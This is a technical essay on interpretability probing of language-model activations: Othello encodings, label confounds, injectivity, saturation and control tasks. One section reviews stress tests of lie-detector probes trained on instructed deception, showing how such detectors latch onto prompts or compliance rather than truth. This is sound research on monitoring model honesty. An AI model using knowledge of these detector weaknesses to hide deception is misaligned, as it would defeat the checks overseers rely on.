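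Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained weights but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached about 75% and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%.

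The two encodings contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, but their scores differ so much because of the four-point pattern from the first section. Let the first number be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and 0 otherwise, and the second be 1 if that player is Black and 0 if White. The disc is then black at (1, 1) and (0, 0), and white at (1, 0) and (0, 1). No straight line separates the black points from the white ones, so a linear probe can't combine the two facts into a colour, even if each is linearly decodable from the activation.

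The size of the failure fits this explanation. About 53% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of the others would score about 76%. Their linear probes scored up to 79.6%, and the later linear probes scored about 75%.

Both sets of results are correct, and Nanda and colleagues present theirs as an addition to the earlier study, but the conclusion about linearity changed. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves can use one procedure for both if it keeps track of "mine" and "yours", although black and white seem the natural labels to someone watching the board. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. In their hypothetical example from physics, a neuron's activation is the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance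 nonlinearly, but it linearly represents squared distance, which appears in Newton's law of gravitation.

A researcher who tries many encodings and reports the best one has the same selection problem as one who reports the best of many layers. Besides its probe score, the mine/yours encoding is supported by an intervention in which Nanda and colleagues changed the network's predicted moves by adding the probe's directions to its activations. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later studied seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, and also concluded that models trained on Othello moves learn the board.

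The Othello label also combines whether a tile is occupied with the colour of its piece. A tile is empty if its name does not appear in the list of moves, so this part of the label can be read almost directly from the input. Li and colleagues left out the occupied/unoccupied task for this reason. Nanda and colleagues tested it, and accuracy rose from 76.8% on the input vectors to 98.9% immediately after the first layer's attention heads, which copy information between positions. Only the colour of occupied tiles requires following the game, so accuracy on those tiles is worth reporting separately.

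### Facts about the model, or about the question

A similar mixture occurs when the target is meant to be a fact about the model. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used about 4,000 competition maths problems to compare a probe for each problem's difficulty for students who had sat the competition with a probe for the model's success rate over repeated attempts. Both probes used activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

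The probes predicted student difficulty with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 (1 would be a perfect ordering) and the model's success with 0.40 to 0.64. A linear model using only weighted word counts showed a similar gap, with 0.72 to 0.74 for student difficulty and 0.25 to 0.47 for the model's success, so the gap doesn't show that the models represent human difficulty much better than their own. In all five settings, using activations instead of word counts raised the correlation more for the model's success (by 0.15 to 0.19) than for student difficulty (by 0.09 to 0.15). These gains are not strictly comparable, since improvement is harder near the top of the scale. The success rates are also noisy. For the largest model, GPT-OSS-20B, they come from only five attempts per problem, which lowers the best correlation any probe could reach.

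Testing a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly on different questions is one way to check that it has not just learned the wording of its training questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on trivia questions and found that they also predicted correct answers on other knowledge datasets, in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method was much weaker on school-level maths problems, with an AUROC of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 according to Lugoloobi and colleagues. Transfer between knowledge datasets makes it less likely that a probe relies on a cue specific to one dataset, but a probe that detected obscure topics would also transfer.

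Predicting actions involves a related ambiguity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a small probe predicted a navigating agent's next move with 45.5% accuracy before the agent's written reasoning and 50.6% after it, against a baseline of 25%. The probe could be using a representation of the route rather than of a decision, because a competent agent usually makes a sensible move and the map determines which moves are sensible. Testing the probe on the agent's poor moves would help distinguish these possibilities. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) more directly studies decisions to call a tool, such as a calculator or search engine. It uses linear probes to detect the decision before the visible reasoning starts, then alters the signal to see how the reasoning changes.

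When an action involves chance, that also limits how well any probe can predict it. If a model calls a tool in six out of ten runs on the same prompt, no probe on its activation before the first generated token can predict more than six of the runs correctly, because that activation is the same in all ten.

### How a target changes from one kind to another

A probe for "needs a tool" can be trained to predict at least three different things. Earlier studies usually had people or a language model judge whether a question requires a tool, which makes the label a property of the question. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) instead ran each model ten times without tools and labelled a question as needing a tool if the model failed at least once. The label can also record whether the model calls the tool.

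Whether a model needs a tool and whether it calls one are labels that often disagree. Cheng and colleagues tested four models on the same 4,000 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B needed a calculator for 14% of the problems but called it on 49%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct needed one for 52% but called it on only 28%. Across the four models, need and action disagreed on 26.5% to 54.0% of the problems. Linear probes could often predict both labels, but in the late layers, at the last position of the prompt, the two probes had nearly perpendicular directions.

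*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 for probes predicting tool necessity in six models. These scores are evidence of self-knowledge only to the extent that the labels track each model's own failures. Even with such labels, a probe may score well by picking up on the wording of the problem. Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems range from one-step additions to multi-digit multiplications, so a probe that detected only the type of problem would predict many of the failures.

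The label can also come from a third party. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents*, studied agents whose record of past steps grows until some of it has to be condensed, which they call compression. They use "recall" for bringing back earlier evidence that is no longer in the active context. They collected 72,912 decision points from 2,521 runs and trained linear probes on activations taken from a frozen model, Qwen3.5-9B, immediately before each action. They kept all decision points from the same question in the same split.

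The probes reached an AUROC of 0.831 for compression and 0.765 for recall. They might only be detecting a long history, so Wang, Yao and colleagues also trained a predictor on context length and number of turns, which scored 0.751 and 0.552 respectively. The gap is large for recall but only 0.08 for compression, where the standard deviations over five random splits were 0.036 for the probe and 0.066 for the predictor. Models that used the wording of the two most recent steps scored about 0.6 or lower on both targets, but they received much less text than the frozen model.

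The probes' labels came from another language model, which read the runs and marked the points where compression or recall was needed. The probes therefore predict an annotator's judgement of the situation rather than the agent's own choices, although the paper's title suggests that they detect something the agent is about to do. In the system that Wang, Yao and colleagues built from these findings, the same frozen Qwen model decides when to compress the history for several other models, whose intentions its activations cannot reveal. The scores are better evidence that a language model's activations contain a useful summary of the task's state, computed from the input, than that they contain the agent's intentions. Wang, Yao and colleagues describe their claims as predictive rather than causal.

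### Labels set by an instruction

Researchers have scrutinized this kind of change most closely in lie detection. Training a lie detector requires many labelled lies, and the easiest way to get them is to instruct the model to lie. The instruction is then part of the input and may determine the label by itself.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe two designs that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used in 2025 for detecting deception more broadly. One, which they took almost unchanged from earlier work by Zou and colleagues, places the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. The training data contain no false statements at all. A probe can separate the two classes perfectly if the activations over the statement still carry information about the instruction. The other design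 uses short scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

Such a probe might still detect lies that nobody asked for, if those lies and instructed lies share an internal signature. Scoring the probe on more data of the same design can't test this, so von Klinski and colleagues had three models answer yes/no questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer. In one test, they kept each answer with the system prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone predicted the label. In the other, they put both answers after the persona's prompt.

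Another test separated truth from compliance with instructions. For example, one prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to rank "(13)", which is correct but in the wrong format, above "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for six of the ten probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What distinguished the two classes in training | Different prompts | Same prompt | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
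| Instruction to be honest or dishonest, same true statement | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenario with a reason to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Instruction to be honest or deceptive, then "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Truthful or dishonest reply to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True or false statement of fact | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| True or false statement, plus questions with an order to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

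When both answers had the same prompt, the scores of probes trained on contrasting instructions or scenarios fell by between 0.12 and 0.57, while those of probes trained on contrasting statements or replies hardly changed. The scores may have fallen because the probes could no longer use the prompt to tell the answers apart. But other differences could also explain the drop, since under a prompt to answer as a flat-earther, the true answer is less likely and disobeys the instruction.

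The compliance test shows that a shared prompt is not enough to separate truth from agreement with the prompt. The probe trained on replies to the same conversation scored 0.032, so it ranked the wrong answer as more truthful about 97% of the time. In its training data, truthful replies repeated information in the system prompt and dishonest replies contradicted it, so the truthful reply was always the one that agreed with the prompt.

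These results also depend on how lying is defined. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when the statement fits the persona. If the target were agreement with the persona's beliefs, every label in the same-prompt test would flip and an AUROC of 0.328 would become 0.672. Their definition makes sense for someone worried about users receiving false information, but a probe that tracks the persona's beliefs quite well can still score low under it.

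### Building labels that the wording does not reveal

The BLiMP sentences "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself" are a minimal pair, meaning that they differ as little as possible but have different labels. They share a topic, a length and most of their words, so the probe cannot use these to tell them apart. But if "itself" appears in every ungrammatical sentence in a dataset and in no grammatical one, the probe can predict the labels just by detecting that word.

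Adding "The cat licked itself" and "The cat licked themselves" fixes this by balancing the wording. Each noun and each pronoun now occurs once in a grammatical sentence and once in an ungrammatical one. Grammaticality depends on the combination of noun and pronoun, as in the four-point pattern, so a logistic regression on word counts ends up with weights of zero. Negation can balance true and false statements in the same way. If a dataset contains both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", neither the word "not" nor the pairing of city and country predicts the label on its own.

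For an agent's decisions, the pairs can be requests that differ only in whether they call for the action. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) uses such pairs within long prompts full of tool descriptions and finds a direction for the decision that transfers across tools, subjects and forms of request.

The context can also change the label while the text at the probed position stays the same. For example, "Yes" can be true or false depending on the question. The last probe in the table was trained this way to separate truth from compliance. In some of the training prompts, Von Klinski and colleagues told the model to give the wrong answer. They then inserted both the right and the wrong answer and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. They read the activation at the end-of-turn token, which is identical in every example. The perfect score on the compliance test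 is unsurprising, as they acknowledge, because they designed the training data to remove that confound. The 0.976 on personas is better evidence, since the training data contained no personas.

Removing known confounds can still leave others. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the compliance test and on two similar tests for other confounds, but its AUROC on personas with the same prompt was 0.171.

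When a probe predicts a fact about a model, the correct label can differ between two models that answer the same questions. In Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic data, at least 1,507 of the 4,000 problems have different labels for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A single predictor that uses only the problem must make the same guess for both models, so on these problems it is right for exactly one of them and averages 50%. Separate text predictors for each model could do better by learning, for example, that one model is worse at long multiplication. A probe on a model's activations has to outperform that model's own text predictor before its score is evidence of anything more specific than that kind of pattern.

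## Why a probe reaches ceiling accuracy when the input determines the label

Probes for part of speech, or for the identity of the word at the probed position, often score close to 100%. The text fully or almost fully determines these labels, which is why the activations contain enough information to predict them. But a linear probe can compute very little, so whether it can use that information depends on how the network arranges its activations. A high score can therefore still be evidence about the network.

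### What a saturated probe is

The ceiling of a test set is the best score that any probe could reach on it. It can be below 100%, for example if some of the test labels are random errors. A probe is saturated for a comparison between layers, models or training checkpoints if all the scores are so close to the ceiling that the test set cannot tell them apart. More exactly, suppose every score lies within δ of the ceiling. Then no two scores can differ by more than δ. If δ is no larger than the smallest difference the test set can resolve, the probe is saturated. (This is unrelated to "layer saturation", a metric for the share of a layer's eigendirections that its activations use.)

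On 3,000 independent test examples, an accuracy of 99.8% has a standard error of about 0.08 points, which is too large to rank two layers that score 99.8% and 99.9%. The same probe easily separates both from a third layer that scores 70%. A score of 99.8% may therefore be saturated for one comparison and informative for another.

### The label must be recoverable

The argument that activations contain the label has two premises:

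1. The label is a function of the input, t = g(s).
2. Distinct inputs have distinct activations, so the network's map from inputs to activations, h = F(s), is one-to-one.

F therefore has an inverse on the activations it produces, and g(F⁻¹(h)) = t. So some function from activations to labels makes no errors. For a finite set of inputs, this function could be a list of activations and their labels. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

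Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, proved a more general version that also covers labels the input only partly determines. Let T be the label, S the sentence and R the activations for the whole sentence. The network computes R from S, so the data processing inequality gives I(T;R) ≤ I(T;S), meaning the activations cannot hold more information about the label than the sentence does. If the map from S to R is one-to-one, S can also be computed from R, so the same inequality gives I(T;S) ≤ I(T;R), and the two quantities are equal.

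Pimentel and colleagues stated the theorem for the language model BERT, but the proof doesn't depend on anything specific to that model. They concluded that if probing is meant to measure how much information about syntax the activations contain, we know the answer before running the experiment, and we would learn about the language rather than the network from a perfect probe.

Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how far a trained probe can be from a perfect one. They trained large nonlinear probes to predict part of speech in eleven languages, using either the activations of a multilingual BERT or fastText vectors, which are the same for every occurrence of a word type. If BERT's activations identify the word type, they contain all the information in the fastText vector, plus the context, so a perfect probe on them would leave no more uncertainty about the tag. But in Turkish the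 probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the probe on fastText only 0.23, and BERT did better in just five of the eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set. They acknowledge that researchers might instead use probes to measure how easily a label can be extracted, which a later section covers.

### Testing whether distinct inputs have distinct activations

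Pimentel and colleagues assumed the second premise and considered it mild. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many points in activation space, so two sentences seem infinitely unlikely to share exactly the same activation. However, this shows only that every sentence could have its own activation. If all of a network's weights were zero, every sentence would have the same one. Several components of a transformer also map some different inputs to the same output. Normalisation, for example, removes differences in scale. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that language models are therefore not invertible on arbitrary vectors, but are invertible on the inputs they actually receive.

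Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of the premise for transformers that read from left to right. Their proof covers all prompts up to a fixed length and the activation at the last token. It has three steps:

1. Take two different prompts and consider the squared distance between their activations as a function of the network's weights. The components of the network are real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around every point. The distance is therefore real-analytic too, and such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume.
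2. To rule out the first case, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. One attention head that copies information from the first token where they differ will do this. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so randomly drawn weights separate all of them with probability one.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it cannot squeeze a region that has volume into a set that has none. After any finite number of steps, the probability is therefore still one.

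Exceptions have to be built deliberately. For example, if two vocabulary items have identical input vectors, swapping one for the other leaves the activations unchanged.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six language models. They compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no pair whose activations were closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. They then recovered prompts from their activations, using an algorithm that works one token at a time and tries candidates for the next token until one reproduces the observed activation. On GPT-2 Small, the algorithm recovered all 100 test prompts, of 20 tokens each, without an error. It needs the activations at every position, so this result does not show that anyone can efficiently recover a prompt from its last activation alone.

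The proof assumes exact real numbers, but computers round them. An activation of GPT-2 Small has 768 entries, which hold at most 12,288 bits in 16-bit arithmetic. Specifying an arbitrary prompt of 1,024 tokens, the model's maximum, from its vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 16,000 bits. Some prompts must therefore share an activation. This hardly matters in practice, because almost all of these prompts are gibberish and a probing dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts.

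Coarser rounding is more of a concern. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models layer by layer and found no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding a model's weights to 4 bits. These results are compatible because rounding the weights doesn't confine the activations to a coarse grid. Von Strauss also notes that the guarantee about training doesn't cover clipping or low-precision updates, both of which are common. The tests make the premise a safe assumption for most probing datasets, although it hasn't been proven for deployed models.

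Even if the full input determines the label, a probe can also be limited by the position of the activation it uses. Pimentel and colleagues give the example "love is blind", where "love" is a noun. In a left-to-right model, the activation at "love" depends only on that first word, which could also be a verb, so the activation doesn't determine the label. BERT doesn't have this problem because it uses context from both directions.

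The other obstacle is that a one-to-one map can still place two inputs extremely close together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was 0.001 apart at layer 1 and 0.620 apart at the last layer. A linear probe needs large weights to give such close points confidently different labels, and the usual regularization penalty discourages them.

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe fails, it isn't because the information is missing. This is right for the last position of a prompt, so we know the information is there before we train a probe. Their proof also applies to networks with random weights, so the presence of the information is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

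### Why a linear probe can be enough

The theorem allows the function from activations to labels to be arbitrarily complicated. To see why a linear one often works, suppose each of m word types has a fixed vector with d entries. Write these vectors as the rows of a table E, and write the labels as a list s of +1s and −1s. A linear probe without an offset labels every type correctly, with scores of exactly +1 and −1, if its weights w satisfy

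Ew = s

If the rows of E are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, the equation Ew = s has a solution for every s. One solution is w = Eᵀ(EEᵀ)⁻¹s, where the inverse exists because the rows are independent. Independence requires m ≤ d, so when d = 768, at most 768 types can have independent vectors.

For example, three word types might have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Suppose a linear probe with weights w should output 1 for + and −1 for −. For the labels +, −, +, the weights must satisfy w₁ = 1, w₁ + w₂ = −1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1, so w = (1, −2, 3). For the labels −, −, +, the same steps give w = (−1, 0, 1).

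| Vector | Score with w = (1, −2, 3) | Score with w = (−1, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The other six ways of labelling the three types have solutions too. The vectors only make it possible to tell the words apart, and the probe's training data determine which label each type gets. This is why a probe can also do well when each word type has a randomly drawn label, as the next section describes.

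A probe of this kind learns nothing about words outside its training data. Training it on only the first two types, labeled + and −, fixes w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2 but leaves w₃ free. A small L2 penalty then sets w₃ to 0. The third word therefore has a score of −2, so the probe labels it − whatever its true label is. For high accuracy on a type-disjoint split, words with the same label have to share some direction, because independent vectors alone are not enough.

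Real vocabularies contain many more word types than an activation has entries, so the words' vectors cannot all be linearly independent, and a linear probe cannot fit every labelling. Cover's theorem gives the fraction of labellings it can fit when the points are in general position. Parts of speech are easier to fit than an average labelling because words of the same category tend to have similar vectors.

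### Adding context

The activation of a word also depends on its context, so we can write it as h = e + c, where e is the input vector of the word type and c is what the layers add. The probe's score is then w·e + w·c. If w solves the equation above, w·e is +1 or −1, and the prediction stays correct as long as w·c does not push the score across zero.

This always holds if |w·c| < 1. Since |w·c| is at most ‖w‖‖c‖, it holds whenever the length of c is below 1/‖w‖. That limit is about 0.27 for w = (1, −2, 3) and about 0.71 for w = (−1, 0, 1), so the same three vectors can be disturbed much more with the second set of labels. For example, c = (0, 0.3, −0.2) has length 0.36. It lowers every score under the first probe by 1.2, which changes both of the words labelled + to −. It lowers every score under the second probe by only 0.2, which leaves all three labels unchanged.

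The direction of c matters as well as its length. Adding (2, 1, 0) does not change the first probe's output, because (1, −2, 3)·(2, 1, 0) = 0. If contexts vary mostly in a few directions, training a probe on many sentences can produce weights that are nearly perpendicular to those directions. High-dimensional activations usually have enough other directions to make this possible.

Treating context as noise makes sense when the label depends only on the word type. But in "they book flights", the context component c lets a probe identify "book" as a verb, because the word's own vector is the same for the noun and the verb.

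### How well linear probes can identify the token at each depth

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of a token's identity remains linearly decodable as the layers add to its vector. It tests Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models and two models trained to produce text embeddings. At each layer, a separate probe applies a linear map to the activation and predicts the vocabulary token whose input vector is closest to the result.

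Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around the middle of the network, partly recovered, and dropped again near the end. The token at the probed position is part of the input throughout, so the first premise of the argument holds at every layer. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered text exactly from GPT-2 Small's hidden layers. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that the middle layers keep the token's identity in a form that is harder for a linear probe to use.

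Part of the dip may occur because these probes are hard to train. A linear map between vectors with thousands of entries has millions of weights, but Rizwan and colleagues typically used up to 3,000 sequences of 50 tokens, or 150,000 tokens, for each data split. A mild penalty also kept each map close to the identity, which favours layers whose activations still resemble the input vectors.

Choosing one token from a whole vocabulary is also much harder than choosing one of 45 part-of-speech tags. A part-of-speech probe only has to separate broad groups of words, so it can stay near ceiling accuracy in layers where token identity is much less decodable.

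### Determined by the input but not linearly decodable

The exclusive or (XOR) of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are equal, is the four-point pattern from earlier sections. The two bits determine the label, and a representation made of them keeps all four inputs distinct. But a linear classifier gets at most three of the four cases right because of a linear dependence among the points.

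We append a constant 1 to each point to allow for an offset. The two points with equal bits become (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), and the other two become (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1). Each pair sums to (1, 1, 2), so for any weights, the two scores in the first pair have the same sum as the two in the second. XOR requires the first two scores to be negative and the other two to be positive, which would make the sums different, so no weights classify all four points correctly. The score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 gets three of the four right, missing only (1, 1).

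A linear probe cannot compute XOR from a representation with two entries, one for each input bit. If the representation instead has four entries, one for each combination of bits, the four possible vectors are linearly independent and a linear probe can compute XOR perfectly. Both representations preserve the whole input. A linear probe therefore reaches ceiling accuracy only if the input determines the label and the label is linearly separable in the representation.

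Many realistic labels are determined by the input but hard for a probe to predict. *Reasoning as State Transition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) probed the language model Qwen2.5-7B before it had written any text. One probe predicted whether a proposed answer to a competition maths problem was correct. The problem and the proposed answer fully determine this label, but the probe scored 64.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. Another probe predicted whether a given person lived in a given house in a logic puzzle. It scored 80.7% on puzzles with two or three houses and 60.3% on those with four or five. These probes were slightly more flexible than ordinary linear probes, because training also slightly adjusted the model's input vectors.

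### What a saturated probe can no longer measure

Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, followed a 1.5-billion-parameter code model, OpenCoder, through its training on about two trillion tokens. For each of 164 elements of Python, such as the `for` loop, Wilam trained a linear probe on the activation at a single token to distinguish prompts where the token serves as that element from prompts where the same token occurs elsewhere, for example in a comment, a string or part of a name. Each prompt was built around one of eight basic code structures, and each test fold contained only structures absent from the probe's training data.

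| Measure | Untrained | 4.19 billion tokens | 83.9 billion tokens | 2,034 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median accuracy | 0.653 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Median margin | 3.2 | 13.8 | 16.5 | 14.8 |
| Median extra loss after removing selected neurons | – | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Median accuracy rose by only 0.001 between the first trained checkpoint, taken after 0.2% of the training data, and the end of training. Someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the model had finished learning these distinctions almost immediately.

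The other two measures show that it kept changing. The margin is a held-out prompt's distance from the probe's boundary, in the probe's own units. Between the second and third trained checkpoints, it fell for 149 of the 164 elements. For the last row, Wilam switched off the neurons that respond most strongly to each element and measured how much the model's loss rose on tokens that Python's grammar determines. The row gives how much more the loss rose than when the same number of random neurons were switched off, for the 16 elements with such tokens. This effect was more than six times as large at the end of training as at the first checkpoint. The margin is somewhat harder to interpret than this effect, because it can also depend on the scale of the activations and the strength of the penalty.

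Scores stayed near ceiling when the metric or the task changed. Median AUROC was 1.000 at every trained checkpoint. A seemingly harder task, distinguishing two grammatical roles of one token (such as `for` in a loop and in a list comprehension), had a median accuracy of 0.999 from the first checkpoint on. Wilam concludes that accuracy cannot rank the model's 24 layers or the 61 versions of it in the study. That is partly an extrapolation, since Wilam probed only one layer in four of those versions. But at least 145 of the 164 elements scored 0.99 or above in every trained model, which leaves little difference to rank by.

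The probe scored 0.653 on the untrained model, even though the prompts were the same and determined the labels just as well as they did later. By the argument of Nikolaou and colleagues, a network with random weights should also keep the prompts distinct. The information was there, but the linear probe could use only a little of it. The later score of 0.998 therefore depends on something the model learned in its first 1,000 training steps, which made the labels linearly decodable. The probe is too saturated to compare trained checkpoints with one another, but it is informative for comparing any of them with the untrained model.

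Saturation can also bias a conclusion about training. Zhang and colleagues compared seven versions of Qwen2.5-7B, from the base model to models trained specifically for reasoning. They found that later training greatly improved the models' written answers but hardly improved what a probe could predict before the model started writing. On four of their 16 tasks, the probe on the base model already scored 100%, so later training could not raise its accuracy, even though the accuracy of written answers on those tasks rose by 11 to 14 points. Only the other 12 tasks, where probe accuracy rose by 1.6 to 12.1 points, are evidence for the claim.

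### Does high accuracy on many examples imply knowledge in the model?

Zhang and colleagues also give a general argument that a small probe cannot reach high accuracy on a large dataset by itself. Suppose there are N examples with two labels, each drawn at random like a coin flip, so that the labels contain N bits of entropy. If the probe's trained parameters can store at most P bits, its predictions can share at most P bits with the labels. At least N − P bits of uncertainty remain. A probe with accuracy a leaves on average at most h(a) bits per label, where h(a) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability a. So h(a) ≥ 1 − P/N, which leads to the bound

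a ≤ ½ + √(0.35 P/N)

For example, if P is 1% of N, expected accuracy is at most 56%. Zhang and colleagues infer that if training accuracy is high, the model's existing parameters must contain significant information about the labels.

The bound is correct for random labels, but the inference fails for labels that follow a simple rule. Suppose a text has one million tokens, all drawn from the three word types from earlier, with the labels +, −, +. The probe has three weights, or 48 bits at 16 bits per weight. With P = 48 and N = 1,000,000, the formula gives a maximum accuracy of 50.4%, but the actual accuracy is 100%. Once we know the word at each position, the million labels contain only three bits of information, one for each word type. The proof fails here because it assumes that predictions can share information with the labels only through the trained parameters. In this example, the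 input identifies each word, so the probe only needs to store the short rule that assigns labels to words.

A high score therefore rules out only the case where the labels are random and the model is uninformative. For almost any real target, we already know that the labels aren't random. The bound also applies only to training accuracy. On held-out data, no probe of any size can predict random labels better than chance, so testing there already rules out this kind of memorisation.

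P is also hard to determine. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the final linear layer of a two-label probe has 7,168 weights. At 16 bits each, they could store about 115,000 bits, while the largest training sets contained 20,000 examples. Using that figure for P puts the bound above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The effective capacity is probably much lower, but the argument requires an estimate of it.

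Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a randomly initialised model is better evidence. One of their tasks, MuseD, is to determine from a list of premises, such as "All S are Q", how two of the terms are related. The four possible relations are "all are", "all are not", "at least one is" and "at least one is not". In one version the probe predicts which of the four holds, and in the other it predicts whether a proposed relation is correct.

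| Version and difficulty | Guessing | Random weights | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false, low | 50.0% | 52.7% | 100% |
| True or false, medium | 50.0% | 51.4% | 100% |
| True or false, high | 50.0% | 51.7% | 92.4% |
| Four choices, low | 25.0% | 57.2% | 100% |
| Four choices, medium | 25.0% | 55.0% | 100% |
| Four choices, high | 25.0% | 35.3% | 89.1% |

The model with random weights scored close to guessing on the true-or-false version, but more than twice as high as guessing on the easier four-choice tasks. Zhang and colleagues describe its results as close to guessing.

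A simple rule could explain the difference. In traditional logic, a conclusion is negative exactly when one of the premises it depends on is negative, and it must be about "at least one" if any of those premises is. At low and medium difficulty every premise is necessary, so whether "not" and "exists" appear in the list largely determines the right relation. A probe could detect these words even from a random network's activations. At high difficulty the list includes irrelevant premises, which make the cue unreliable, and the random network's score drops to 35.3%.

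The same cue would not help a linear probe in the true-or-false version. The false statements there swap "all are" with "at least one is not", and "all are not" with "at least one is". To use the cue, the probe would have to check whether the premises and the proposed relation are both universal or both not, which is an XOR problem.

This explanation is a conjecture. Training a classifier only on counts of "not" and "exists" could test it. If it is right, scoring 100% on the easier four-choice tasks, as the pretrained model did, may require very little deduction. The high-difficulty tasks would then be better evidence of what pretraining contributes, because the cue is weaker there and the pretrained model still scored 89.1%.

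## Control tasks and selectivity

If an activation identifies the word, a probe can score well on a distinction that the network doesn't make. *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The network in the example produces only two symbols, so it doesn't distinguish R from S. But real activations usually also reveal the word, so a probe can learn from labelled examples which words are R and which are S.

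To measure how much a probe can do in this way, Hewitt and Liang use control tasks, in which they train the same kind of probe on random labels.

### A random tag for every word type

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-annotated newspaper text with 45 tags. For each word type v, they drew one tag, C(v), independently at random from the distribution of real tags over word tokens, so common tags are also common in the control task. They then gave every token of v the tag C(v), regardless of context. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the control tags.

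Their other target was the dependency edge, the position in the sentence of the word that a given word depends on. The possible labels range from 1 to the length of the sentence, so a fixed number for each word type would not work. Each type instead gets one of three rules with equal probability: attach to itself, to the first word, or to the last word. This is how it might look for one sentence:

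| Position and word | Real tag | Control tag | Real edge | Control rule | Control edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 The | determiner | verb | 2 | first word | 1 |
| 2 dog | noun | preposition | 3 | last word | 5 |
| 3 chased | verb | noun | not scored | – | not scored |
| 4 the | determiner | verb | 5 | first word | 1 |
| 5 cat | noun | number | 3 | itself | 5 |

The main verb depends on no other word, so the evaluation leaves it out. The control edges don't have to form a valid grammatical tree, because the probe predicts each edge separately.

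The researcher assigns a control label to each word type at random. After that, the label is a deterministic function of the input, like the labels in the previous section, so activations that keep the inputs distinct contain all the information about it. But nothing in training would make a network give similar vectors to all the words that happened to be assigned "preposition", so a probe has to learn the label of each word type separately.

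### The ceiling of a control task

Let s be the share of test tokens whose word type occurs in the training data, and c the share of the most common tag. For a type seen in training, a perfect memoriser knows the label. For an unseen type, the training data contain no information about C(v), because the draws were independent. The best strategy is to guess the most common tag, which is right with probability c. The ceiling is therefore, on average over the random draws,

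s + (1 − s)c

With s = 0.95 and c = 0.13, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.9565, or 95.65%. For dependency edges, three rules are equally likely, so c is about 1/3 and the same s gives 96.7%.

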